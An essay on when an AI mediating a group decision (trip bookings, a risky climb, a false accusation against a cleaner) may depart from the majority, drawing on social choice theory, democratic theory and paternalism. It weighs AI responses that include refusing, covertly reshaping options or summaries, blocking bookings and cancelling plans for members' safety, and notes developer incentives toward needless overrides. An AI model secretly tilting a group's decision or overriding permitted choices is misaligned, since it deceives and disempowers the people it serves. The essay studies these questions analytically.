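# When an AI mediating a group decision should override the majority on ethical grounds

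## What does an AI do when it mediates a group decision, and how can it depart from the majority?

An AI mediator is an AI system that collects the views of several people and turns them into a shared recommendation, text or action. Unlike a chatbot with one user, it serves several people whose wishes often conflict, so it needs a procedure for combining their preferences into one result. That procedure usually favours what most of the group wants. When the majority's choice seems unfair to a member or harmful to someone who had no say, the AI can go along with it, object, decline to help, or bring about a different result. Which of these it should do is partly a question about democracy and partly one about engineering, since the system's builders must choose some behaviour, even if only by leaving the default in place.

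Mediation has up to six steps. The AI collects views as votes, ratings or free text, summarises them, and lists the options. It then applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns individual preferences into one group choice. It recommends the result and, in some systems, carries it out, for instance by booking rooms or sending a letter. The AI's discretion varies a lot between steps. It has almost none when counting hands but a great deal when writing a summary, because it can open with one member's objection, leave it until last, or omit it.

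Older tools had little discretion. Doodle, the scheduling service, uses majority voting to choose time slots. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) class it as a very basic group recommender, meaning software that suggests one item to several people. A language model can do more, such as turning the remark "I loved the plot but hated the violence" into numerical preferences. Lubos and colleagues also expect language models to propose which aggregation rule a group should use, which a designer would otherwise fix in advance. They list designing and validating such proposals among the open research problems.

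### Assistants with several users at once

In October 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, announced Copilot Groups, which let up to 32 people share one conversation with the company's assistant. Copilot would summarise the thread, propose options, tally votes and split up tasks, which covers nearly all the steps described above. SiliconANGLE's *Meet Mico* (2025) gives the example of a group planning a trip who ask the assistant for hotel suggestions and have it poll everyone on their preferences. OpenAI announced a similar feature in November. Its *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) promoted the feature for finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes and for settling friendly debates with "an impartial referee". ChatGPT followed the conversation and used context to determine when to reply.

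Both companies began withdrawing these features within a year. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, though people outside the UK can still post in existing chats for now. Microsoft began removing Group Chat account by account on August 18, 2026, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. Both companies said they did this to simplify their products.

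Most of what remains in late 2026 is office software. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Tag for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude in each channel, shared by everyone there, that can take initiative and carry out tasks with the tools an administrator connects. Anthropic's *Turn threads into docs and tickets* includes sample requests for Claude to write a one-page record of what the group decided, which options it rejected and why, and to file the thread as a ticket and assign the work. Microsoft offers Facilitator, an agent for Teams meetings that takes shared notes, summarises decisions and open questions, and records follow-up tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe agents that can answer follow-up messages in Slack threads.

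These products mostly summarise discussions and carry out decisions, leaving the choosing to people. They also increasingly act without being asked. Microsoft (2026) plans to have Facilitator fill gaps in a meeting's knowledge unprompted, starting in February 2027. Since August 2026, Claude Tag has read the whole channel and chosen whether to reply briefly, do deeper work in a thread, add to work already under way, or stay silent. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) says the company grades these choices against a rubric, with criteria such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is, and whether a person is better suited to respond. An ethical objection to a colleague's plan might well fail the last criterion, since there is nearly always a person in the channel who could raise it. According to Anthropic's *When Claude responds*, any member can remove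 Claude from a channel with one command, unless an administrator has restricted this.

### The Habermas Machine

The most carefully tested AI mediator is probably the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

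In this procedure, about five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another. One language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group. Another, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system runs an election with these predicted rankings as ballots, under a rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Members then rank a set of statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts, the members rank those, and finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

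To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the human mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but no different in whether they included the minority view. In three further sets of groups, participants critiqued a statement and then preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked what they had just put effort into, the team ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but only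 some of the new drafts drew on them. The groups ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher.

The machine does more than restate the majority's position. The researchers measured how close each statement was in meaning to each member's opinion. The first statements gave the minority about its proportional weight, and the revised ones gave it more, yet the groups preferred the revised ones. So an AI can give a minority more than its proportional weight with the members' approval, at least when the product is a paragraph on public policy that has no consequences for anyone. The system optimizes only for approval and has no separate test for whether its statements are fair or decent.

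### Three rules and the access case

Suppose five colleagues are choosing where to stay on a work trip, and an AI mediator asks each of them to rate a lodge and one other place from 0 to 10. One colleague uses a wheelchair and cannot enter the lodge.

| | Colleague 1 | Colleague 2 | Colleague 3 | Colleague 4 | Colleague 5 | Sum | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lodge | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
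| Hotel | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 6 |

Under majority vote, each colleague backs the place they rated higher, and the lodge wins 4 to 1. Under the Additive rule, the option with the highest sum of members' ratings wins, which is again the lodge, 34 to 32. Under the Least Misery rule, the option with the highest minimum rating wins, which is the hotel, 6 to 0. Averaging the ratings gives the same winner as adding them if everyone rates every option. Lubos and colleagues describe averaging and least misery as two standard strategies in group recommenders.

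The Additive rule takes account of how strongly the fifth colleague feels, but only up to the limit of the rating scale. The four others prefer the lodge by 3, 3, 2 and 2 points, which makes 10, and the fifth prefers the hotel by 8, so the lodge wins. If the fifth colleague had given the hotel a 10, the highest possible rating, the two places would only have tied at 34. Being shut out of the building can count for at most 10 points, which four mild preferences are enough to cancel.

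The Least Misery rule protects the fifth colleague here, but for a poor reason, since it rejects the lodge over a score of 0 without considering why someone gave it. A 0 from somebody who disliked log cabins would also rule out the lodge, as would a 0 from somebody who wanted the hotel and had worked out how the rule operates. Lubos and colleagues warn that group members sometimes distort their preferences to manipulate the outcome, and a rule that gives every member a veto encourages this. The lodge looks like the wrong choice because of a fact about a wheelchair and a doorway, which is not in the table. An AI that has read the group's messages may know that fact, and this is the main reason to think it could do better than a formula.

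Whether the AI departs from the majority depends on what the group had agreed. If the five had chosen the Least Misery rule beforehand, the hotel is their decision. If they had agreed to vote and the AI switched to Least Misery after seeing the ballots, it changed the result, even though the arithmetic is the same. In practice, many groups agree on no rule and just ask where they should stay. Then there is no finished majority decision to override, and the AI's choice of rule is part of how the decision gets made. Lubos and colleagues point out that no general set of rules specifies which strategy fits which case, so the AI can't look up the correct one.

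### The climb case and the cleaner case

In the access case, the majority's choice excludes a dissenter, meaning a group member who opposed that choice. Two other cases differ in who is made worse off.

In the climb case, five friends vote 4 to 1 for a risky winter climb that anyone may skip. The dissenter can stay at home, but would miss the day and perhaps be teased. The four who voted for the climb face the danger. If the AI objects, it is objecting to a risk they want to take with their own safety, and it may also be wrong about how dangerous the mountain is.

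In the cleaner case, all five members of a group have damaged a room and agree to blame the cleaner. They ask the AI to write the message. Because they all agree, every aggregation rule selects the plan, including majority vote, the Additive rule and Least Misery. The plan harms the cleaner, who is an outsider, meaning someone affected by the decision who has no part in making it. Nobody asked for her rating, so the rules don't count it. A mediator built like the Habermas Machine would look for the wording that the five would most readily endorse. Nothing in that procedure would prevent it from producing a false accusation, although the language model inside it might refuse for other reasons. To depart from the group here, the AI has to bring in an interest that no member raised.

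### From going along to getting in the way

An AI mediator that has doubts about a popular choice can respond in about seven ways. The table lists them roughly in order of force, using the access case as the example.

| Response | What the AI does | What the group can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | Books the lodge | Have its choice |
| Ask a question | Asks whether everyone can get into the lodge | Answer, and carry on |
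| Flag | Points out that the lodge excludes a colleague and that this seems unfair | Book the lodge anyway |
| Offer alternatives | Adds a lodge with step-free access to the list | Ignore the addition |
| Refuse | Openly declines to book the lodge | Book it without the AI |
| Reshape | Drops the lodge from the list, slants the summary, or changes the aggregation rule | Reverse the change, if anyone notices |
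| Block | Cancels the booking the group made | Have its choice only by getting round the AI |

An AI flags a concern when it openly states an ethical objection and leaves the decision with the group. It refuses when it openly declines to recommend, draft or carry out the group's choice, which leaves the group free to act without it. It reshapes a decision when it changes the options, the summary or the aggregation rule so that the result is different. An override is any refusal, reshaping or block, so flagging, questions and suggestions do not count.

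The mild responses can achieve more than you would expect from their place in the table. If the four colleagues didn't know that the lodge has steps, they never decided to exclude anyone, and one question may be enough to change the vote. A question about the avalanche forecast might have a similar effect in the climb case. A question would do little in the cleaner case, where the group already knows the facts.

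How much force a response has also depends on whether the AI is advising or acting. If it only recommends the hotel, the colleagues can still book the lodge. If they rely on it to make the booking, a refusal means they have to do it themselves, and if it holds the only login to the company's travel account, a refusal comes close to blocking them. Some companies use this distinction to divide work between people and AI. In an interview with Anthropic, Bose of the software company Asana described the principle behind its AI Teammates as "autonomous on execution, but humans own the decisions", and counted flagging compliance gaps as part of execution. That division works well for drafting briefs but badly in the case of the cleaner, where the humans have already made the decision and execution consists of writing the lie, so an AI that left all moral judgement to the deciding stage would write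 it.

An AI can reshape a decision openly or covertly. If it tells the colleagues that it has ranked the places by lowest rating, and why, they can tell it to go back to the vote. It reshapes the decision covertly if it uses the same ranking without telling them and presents the hotel as the group's preference. Covert reshaping can also favour the majority, and it can be unintentional. Lubos and colleagues suspect that language models may over-represent the dominant opinions in a group. A summary that leaves out why the fifth colleague gave a zero favours the lodge, and affects the outcome as much as a change of rule would.

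The word "override" therefore covers acts that need separate justification. A refusal concerns only the AI's own part, so one can believe that nobody may stop the group from sending its accusation and still think the AI need not write it. Open reshaping needs an argument that a different rule or list is fairer and that it is the AI's place to choose it. Covert reshaping also needs a defence of deceiving the people the AI is supposed to serve, who cannot correct a mistake they do not know about. A block takes away something the group could otherwise have done, so in the climb case it has to be justified to the four adults who understood the risk and wanted to go. A good argument for refusing to frame a cleaner does not justify secretly tilting a vote about hotels. Similarly, an experiment on how people react to an assistant that openly declines a task is weak evidence of how they would react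 to discovering that it had secretly changed the count.

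## How far does a majority's authority reach?

Four of the five colleagues in the access case voted for the lodge. If the AI mediator books the hotel instead, those four can complain that it set their votes aside, and the complaint has some force even if the hotel is the better choice. The strength of the complaint depends on why a majority's vote should bind anyone. Philosophers have mostly asked this about states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy broadly enough to include families, voluntary organisations and firms. Arguments based on equality among people who share a decision also apply fairly well to a group chat.

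### The case for letting the vote stand

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only procedure that satisfies four modest conditions. The philosopher List, in *Social Choice Theory*, states them roughly as follows:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
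- Neutrality: if everybody switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some people move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result never turns against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

When five people vote between two places, there are 32 possible combinations of votes. A voting rule assigns each combination one of three outcomes: a win for one place, a win for the other, or a tie. Of the 3 to the power of 32 possible rules, about 1.9 quadrillion, only majority rule meets all four conditions.

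An AI that sometimes returns a different winner must therefore break at least one of the theorem's conditions. Counting the wheelchair user's vote five times would break anonymity. If the AI instead presumes against any building that a member can't enter, it breaks neutrality, because it no longer treats the two places alike. List thinks a breach of neutrality may be justifiable, and gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as an example. A presumption against shutting out a colleague looks similar. So the theorem doesn't prove that the AI is wrong to depart from the vote, but anyone who defends the departure must name the inequality and give a reason for it.

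The theorem also applies only to choices between two options, and it doesn't account for how strongly people care. Suppose three friends add a campsite to the list. One prefers the lodge to the hotel to the campsite, another the hotel to the campsite to the lodge, and the third the campsite to the lodge to the hotel. Two out of three then prefer the lodge to the hotel, the hotel to the campsite, and the campsite to the lodge. Nicolas de Condorcet described such a cycle in 1785. The friends have no majority choice for an AI to override, and if the AI holds votes between two places at a time, the order it picks decides the winner.

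A separate argument rests on what the members have accepted. John Locke held that people who agree to form a society thereby agree to majority rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Peter Singer's version is that when people disagree, anyone who insists on their own plan is in effect asking to be dictator, and an equal vote is a fair compromise because everyone gives up that claim. According to Harrison's *Democracy* (1998), Singer also argued that taking part in a democratic procedure obliges people to accept its results. A colleague who votes in a poll hoping to win can't fairly call polls illegitimate after losing.

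People also have a self-interested reason to accept such a compromise. Under the Rae-Taylor theorem, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting their way if each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options. That holds for people who don't know which side they will be on. The fifth colleague takes the same chances as the rest when the five choose a restaurant, but when they choose between buildings with and without steps, that colleague knows in advance which side they will be on, and probably how the vote will go.

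### Equal standing

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, gives what is probably the deepest argument for deference. People disagree about what justice requires, and nobody's judgement is free of bias, but each person has an interest in being able to see that others treat them as an equal. If one faction imposes its own idea of fairness, even a good one, everyone else can see that their judgement counted for less. An equal vote visibly avoids this. Christiano calls the underlying principle public equality. On this account the vote has value in itself, and it follows, according to Ten's *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, that citizens must obey even a mistaken decision, up to certain limits.

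In the lodge case, the argument implies that the AI wrongs the four colleagues by ranking its own judgement above theirs, even when it judges well. A 2016 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians disputes a step in this reasoning. Christiano holds that treating one person's judgement as superior in effect treats that person's interests as more valuable. The post calls this puzzling. A patient who defers to a doctor does not think the doctor's health matters more. The post traces Christiano's claim to a worry about self-serving bias, that people with extra power will use it for themselves. This worry applies only weakly to an AI mediator, which won't stay at either place, but it may apply more strongly to the company behind the AI.

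Some philosophers defend majority rule by appeal to liberty. They argue that just as individuals are free to make some bad decisions about their own lives, a group is free to make bad or even unjust decisions about the activities its members share. But the losing side never chose the outcome. If freedom means living only under decisions you agreed to, it requires unanimity, and groups vote because they can't reach unanimity.

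### When the one overruling is an AI

All these arguments would apply to a bossy human chair. An AI mediator faces further objections.

The AI is not a member of the group, so it has no vote and nothing at risk. A colleague who holds out against the lodge has a vote, and risks the goodwill of four people by using it. If the hotel turns out to be dismal, five people spend three nights there, and the AI may never learn how the stay went. People often want such detachment in a referee, and it might make the AI's opinion more useful, but it doesn't give the AI a claim to decide. Marmor's *Authority Equality and Democracy* argues that different principles of equality should govern the deliberation and decision stages of democracy. If something like that is right, an AI could speak up strongly in the discussion without taking any share of the decision, which is roughly the difference between a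 flag and an override.

The AI also answers to a company. Members who dislike how a human chair behaves can argue with them, complain about them or pick somebody else. They can remove an AI from the conversation, but they can't change how its developer trained it, and they may not know what instructions it has. One false accusation written by an assistant for a group could become a news story, while a thousand climbing trips cancelled because of needless overrides would not. This gives the developer a reason to prefer false overrides to missed wrongs that has nothing to do with the groups' interests. Developers also have reasons to avoid false overrides, such as customers' dislike of being lectured.

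Scale is the objection I would expect a defender of majority rule to press hardest, so to speak, and no human chair faces it.

Human mediators' mistakes vary from group to group, but a model repeats the same mistake in every group that uses it. Suppose 100,000 groups a year consult a model that overestimates the danger of winter climbs. Some human mediators would object and others wouldn't, but the model would object every time, so its error would have the effect of a national policy that no legislature had passed. People with unusual but harmless ways of living would fare worst. If the model is biased against hunting, for example, hunters lose in every group they join, even groups made up entirely of hunters.

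The same point counts against an AI that always complies. A model that will write any accusation a group asks for will do so in every group, so never objecting is also a policy applied at scale. Developers can at least publish such a policy and correct it for everybody at once, which nobody can do with the habits of 100,000 human chairs. Scale is therefore a stronger reason for predictable rules and mild responses than for never intervening.

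### Where the authority runs out

Alexis de Tocqueville devoted a section of *Democracy in America* (1835) to the tyranny of the majority. John Stuart Mill took up the phrase in *On Liberty* (1859) and argued that a majority can oppress people through opinion and custom as well as through law, and that this oppression is harder to escape because it reaches further into everyday life. In the climb case, no vote compels the fifth friend to go, but a week of jokes about cowardice might. Mill would allow compulsion only to prevent harm to others. This rule protects the fifth friend from the other four, and it also protects the four from an AI that would overrule them for their own safety.

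Ronald Dworkin held that rights are part of what makes a majority's decision democratic. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), he argued that a majority can speak for the whole community only if every member has a part in the decision, a stake in it, and some independence from it. Otherwise, some people are simply giving orders to others. Members have a part if they have a vote and a voice. They have a stake if the others give their interests the same concern as anyone else's when deciding. They have independence if they remain responsible for their own convictions and way of life.

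The fifth colleague had a part in the decision, since they rated both places. Whether they had a stake depends on what the other four knew. If the four didn't know about the steps, they only made a mistake. If they knew and booked the lodge anyway, without looking for a ramp or another building, they treated their colleague's presence as optional. The vote is 4 to 1 either way, but on Dworkin's view it carries much less authority if the four knew.

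Christiano derives the limits of a majority's authority from the principle that grounds it. An equal vote binds people because it publicly treats them as equals, so a decision that plainly denies someone's equality destroys the reason for obeying it. He distinguishes this from a case where the majority keeps its authority but something else outweighs it. Suppose a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every majority decision kept some weight, he argues, that weight should sometimes justify so small a violation. He thinks it never does, and concludes that such a decision has no authority at all.

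When a majority decision crosses these limits, an AI doesn't need to weigh four mild preferences against one exclusion, because the four votes no longer count. But the limits protect only core democratic and liberal rights and an economic minimum, and Christiano accepts that a decision can be a major injustice without crossing them. Knowingly leaving a disabled colleague outside on a work trip, in front of everybody, comes close to a public denial of equality, while giving a colleague the smallest bedroom does not.

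He also argues that voting is especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes, though he doesn't require this. The stakes are unequal in the access case, where four people would gain slightly nicer rooms and one would lose the trip. He holds, too, that a majority's authority fails when there is a persistent minority, a sizeable group that almost never gets its way. An assistant that has worked with the same team for a year may be better placed than any member to notice that one person has lost nearly every vote.

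None of this means that somebody else should take over. Christiano judges a court that strikes down laws by whether it reliably stops decisions that violate public equality and reliably lets the others through. He isn't sure that American courts pass. To pass the same test, an AI mediator would have to miss few wrongs and rarely override the majority by mistake. Christiano is wary of such guardians in general, since it is "hard to see" how handing power to an even smaller minority would reliably protect the minority at risk. Even when an intervention is justified, it would have been better for the voters to get the decision right themselves. The four can still do that if the AI asks about the steps and leaves them to change their minds, but not if it books the hotel itself.

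### What if the group disagrees about rights?

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, replied to Dworkin that people disagree about rights as well. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argued that a list of rights can't settle the matter when each side has its own list in good faith. Somebody must decide, and judges also decide by voting, which raises the question of why nine judges' votes should count for more than those of millions of citizens. An AI that enforces rights against a group raises the same question, because it enforces its developer's reading of them or whatever reading emerged from training.

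Waldron limited this claim to societies with democratic institutions and courts in reasonably good order, a general commitment to individual and minority rights, and persistent good-faith disagreement about what those rights are. A five-person chat meets these conditions only partly at best.

Waldron's argument for legislatures over courts doesn't settle whether to trust a group chat's majority or the AI mediating it, because the chat lacks the strengths of a legislature and the AI lacks those of a court. A legislature has elections, committees, an organised opposition and repeated debates. In a chat, whoever replies first can shape the outcome, one member may be the others' manager, and everyone can see how the others vote. The AI usually hears no arguments from two prepared sides, and nobody can appeal its decision.

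A group's commitment to rights and its good faith vary from case to case. The colleagues might sincerely disagree about how far a team should accommodate one member's needs, for instance if the only accessible hotel were two hours from the client. Waldron's reply is strong in that case, and an AI that overruled them would just be adding a sixth opinion and treating it as decisive. The group in the cleaner case has no such disagreement. All five know that the cleaner didn't damage the room, and they would be outraged if someone did the same to them.

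Waldron also pointed out that losing a vote about rights is not the same as suffering tyranny. In a large country, each side of a vote about minority rights usually includes members of both the minority and the majority. The danger of tyranny grows when the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake. In a group of five, the only wheelchair user can easily be the only dissenter, and nobody else may know how a flight of steps affects that person's working day.

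An AI also can't defer to the group on every question. People may disagree about the voting method itself, and a vote on the method would need its own method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this regress as a problem for the argument from fair compromise. If the group never named a voting rule, the AI can't defer to it on which rule to use.

### Two readers and one book

Rights can conflict with unanimous wishes as well as with majority ones. The economist Amartya Sen proved this with an example about a novel. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the complaint that majority decision is illiberal. On this view, if you want pink walls, you should have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. The paper then requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, whichever of the two they prefer.

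In the example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd person. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude be made to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
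| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose an aggregator tries to rank the three outcomes while respecting both personal choice and unanimity.

1. It compares "nobody reads it" with "the prude reads it". The only difference is what the prude reads, so the prude decides, and "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
2. It compares "the lewd reads it" with "nobody reads it". This is the lewd's own business, so "the lewd" ranks above "nobody".
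3. It compares "the prude reads it" with "the lewd reads it". Both people prefer the prude to read it, so by unanimity "the prude" ranks above "the lewd".

Together, these principles rank "the prude reads" above "the lewd reads," "the lewd reads" above "nobody reads," and "nobody reads" above "the prude reads." So whichever outcome the aggregator recommends, its principles rank another one higher. Sen's theorem shows more generally that no aggregator that must handle every possible set of preferences can guarantee both unanimity and even this small amount of personal liberty.

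A better language model won't resolve this, because the requirements themselves conflict. Its designers have to decide which requirement gives way. If the AI lets each person choose whether to read the book, the lewd reads it, although both would have preferred that the prude read it. If it follows their shared preference, it gives the prude a novel that the prude would rather nobody read. Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people might waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. The AI could then propose a deal in which the prude reads the book to keep it from the lewd, but it would have to ask them, and somebody would have to check that the prude read it. Later attempts to escape the result have not removed it. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung extended it to people who each describe the same events in their own way, a case in which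 some had hoped the conflict would soften.

The trouble comes from preferences about other people's lives, which are common in group chats. A team may have views on what one member eats, when another logs off, or whether a quiet member should come to karaoke. An AI that adds up every stated preference counts all of these. If it instead ignores some of them because they concern somebody else's business, it will sometimes recommend an outcome that everybody likes less than an alternative. That tradeoff seems worth making for most personal matters, but the designers should know that they have chosen it.

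### What a minority gets from an average

Instead of holding a vote, an AI mediator might average everyone's preferences, which sounds gentler on the losing side. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes how averaging treats that side in a proposal for self-driving cars. The proposal grew out of the Moral Machine, an online project in which millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. It describes each person's preferences as a vector, a list of weights on features such as the number of deaths, and averages the vectors. The car then picks the outcome that scores highest on the averaged weights.

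Their model has two blocs, a majority and a minority, and everyone within a bloc has the same weights. The angle between the two vectors measures disagreement: at 0 degrees the blocs agree about everything, and at 180 degrees about nothing. Let α be the minority's share of the population and θ the angle. The averaged vector then lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ),

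and the minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputed choices. For a minority of one in five, like the dissenter in the access case, this gives about 18% of disputes at 60 degrees, 16% at 90 degrees and 6% at 150 degrees. The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement, because opposed weights cancel and leave mostly the majority's direction behind.

Those figures assume that people report honestly. If people can misreport, the majority can always exaggerate just enough to bring the average back to what it really wants. The minority exaggerates too, but it has fewer people to move the average. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two blocs' reports are stable, meaning that neither bloc could gain by changing its own. When the blocs are nearly opposite and close in size, no stable pair of reports exists.

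In a straight vote between two uniform blocs, the majority would also win every dispute, so honest averaging helps the minority a little, but it gives them less than the proportional influence that the word "average" suggests. The Habermas Machine's first drafts came closer to proportional influence, but that was measured by similarity of meaning, not by disputes won. The result on averages is also purely theoretical. It involved no participants, real groups rarely divide into two uniform blocs, and the model draws its options evenly from every direction.

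Feffer and colleagues also considered taking the median weight on each feature, which removes the incentive to lie but lets the majority win everything even when everyone is honest. Another rule picks one person at random and follows their preferences. It also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives groups influence in proportion to their size, but economists have long disliked it for leaving so much to chance. In the access case, it would give the fifth colleague a one-in-five chance of getting into the building, which is proportional but of little use to someone who needs to attend the meeting. Proportional influence makes sense for recurring differences of taste, but a claim not to be shut out can't be divided into shares.

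### Do people want the highest total?

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which formula people think makes a fair compromise. It compared the Additive rule, which adds the members' benefits, with the Nash product, which multiplies them. Multiplying can favor a more equal outcome even when the total benefit is lower. If two groups gain 101 each and a third gains 1, the total is 203 and the product is 10,201. If all three gain 51, the total falls to 153 but the product rises to 132,651.

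The researchers asked American adults to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on proposals, such as cutting the cost of a medical visit. Each participant saw three proposals affecting three equal groups and picked the best compromise. Participants in one condition saw only the numbers, while those in three others also saw charts that showed the total as an area, the product as a volume, or both. Each condition had 102 participants.

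Where the two formulas disagreed, 54% of answers matched the Nash product when participants saw only numbers, and between 67% and 76% did when they saw charts. Between 11% and 18% of answers matched the highest total. Participants also preferred the Nash product to a rule that looks only at the worst-off group, which is the idea behind Least Misery. So the Additive rule, a common default in software, and Least Misery, its usual rival, both seem to be poor guides to what people regard as a fair compromise.

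A single rating of 0 would make the product of the colleagues' ratings 0 and act as a veto, so the study allowed no benefit below 1. With the fifth colleague's 0 raised to 1, the lodge scores 9 × 9 × 8 × 8 × 1 = 5,184 and the hotel wins with twice that, 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 8 = 10,368. The two would have tied if the fifth colleague had rated the hotel 4 instead of 8.

This evidence applies only partly to real group decisions. Participants judged hypothetical policies for other people and had no vote of their own to lose. Asking for the best "compromise" may also nudge people towards an even split. When shown only numbers, just 42% chose the proposal that both formulas favoured, against 33% by guessing, so many of those participants probably struggled with the task. The choice of formula may not often matter, since the two disagreed in 15% of cases in one existing dataset about values and in under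 1% of cases from the Moral Machine. The Nash product, like Least Misery, also doesn't account for the reason behind a low rating. It is a reasonable default when a group has named no rule, but it does not entitle an AI to recount a finished vote.

### Applying this to the three cases

In the access case, most of the arguments for deference are weak. The stakes are far from equal, and the person with the most at stake was outvoted and will keep being outvoted on questions of steps. If the four knew all this and went ahead, their vote may have little authority left. But that doesn't by itself give the AI authority to pick the hotel. Nobody gave it that power, so the decision naturally goes back to the five. The fifth colleague's wishes matter too. They may prefer to skip the trip, or may not want their body discussed in front of the whole team, so asking them privately could be kinder than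 objecting publicly on their behalf.

The climb case depends much less on majority authority, because the vote doesn't bind anyone. Four people have each decided to take a risk, and they learn from the count only that others have decided the same. Whether an AI may protect them from their own choice is a question about paternalism. The AI can fairly check whether the fifth friend really is free to stay at home.

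In the cleaner case, the 5 to 0 vote doesn't settle the matter, because the person with the most to lose was never asked. Unanimity carries great weight when everyone affected has agreed, since nobody is left with a complaint. But the cleaner didn't accept the procedure, and a group's right to make bad decisions about its shared activities doesn't extend to her job. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy* treats it as an open question whether people outside a group may be entitled to a say in its decisions. Including the cleaner in the vote wouldn't have protected her, however, since the plan would still have passed 5 to 1. She needs a claim that holds regardless of the vote, and the claim not to take the blame for something you didn't do is among the least controversial claims of that kind.

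The objections to the AI's own standing are also much weaker here. The AI isn't a member of the group, it answers to a company, and it behaves the same way across thousands of groups. These are all reasons to keep it from governing the five, but it doesn't govern them by declining to write the message.

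## Is it paternalism to stop a group from doing what most of it wants?

If an AI mediator refuses to plan a winter climb for four adults who want to go, they will probably feel that it is treating them like children. Philosophers call such treatment paternalism. Whether the complaint is fair depends on whom the AI is protecting and from whom, which is harder to work out for a group than for one person.

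Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about majorities and rights) defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his analysis, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by omitting it, if:

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does it without Y's consent; and
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

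A flag usually does not meet the first condition, since the friends are as free to climb after a warning as they were before it. Cancelling their booking for their own safety meets all three. Some less obvious acts do too, because Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, discusses a doctor who tells a dying mother that her son is doing well, though the doctor knows the son has just died trying to escape from prison. An AI that left a good weather forecast out of its summary to keep the friends off the mountain would deceive them for their own good in much the same way.

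*A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector, 2006) quotes in full a broader definition that Seana Shiffrin gave in a 2000 article on contract law. By this definition, A is paternalistic towards B if A substitutes her own judgement or agency for B's, over B's own interests or other matters legitimately within B's control, because she regards hers as better or likely to be better. A need not aim to benefit B, and a refusal to act can count. For example, an AI that rewrites a club's newsletter because it rates the members' taste as poor may not expect to make them any better off, but it has taken over something that was theirs to decide.

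Shiffrin concedes that her definition depends on a further account of what lies within a person's control. In a group, that is often what is in dispute. Four colleagues can clearly decide where they themselves will sleep, but it is less clear that they can decide to hold a work trip in a building the fifth can't enter.

### One vote, several people

In a group vote, people make choices for themselves and also impose choices on others, so one intervention can be paternalistic towards one member and not towards another. Suppose three of the four climbers are experienced and the other is a beginner who can't recognise an avalanche slope. If the AI cancels the trip for the beginner's sake, it also stops three people who needed no protection from climbing. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, because it restricts more people than it protects. An AI can avoid it by sending the beginner a private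 message instead of issuing a refusal that affects everybody.

Feinberg discusses a similar problem about laws against duelling. Richard Arneson's definition implies that if 99% of citizens want such a law, it is paternalistic only towards the 1% who would rather duel. Feinberg objects to calling the same law paternalistic towards some people and not others, and prefers to classify it by its purpose. That may be sensible for a legislature, which can't consult every citizen. But an AI in a chat with five people can often see who wants what, so Arneson's approach seems more useful there.

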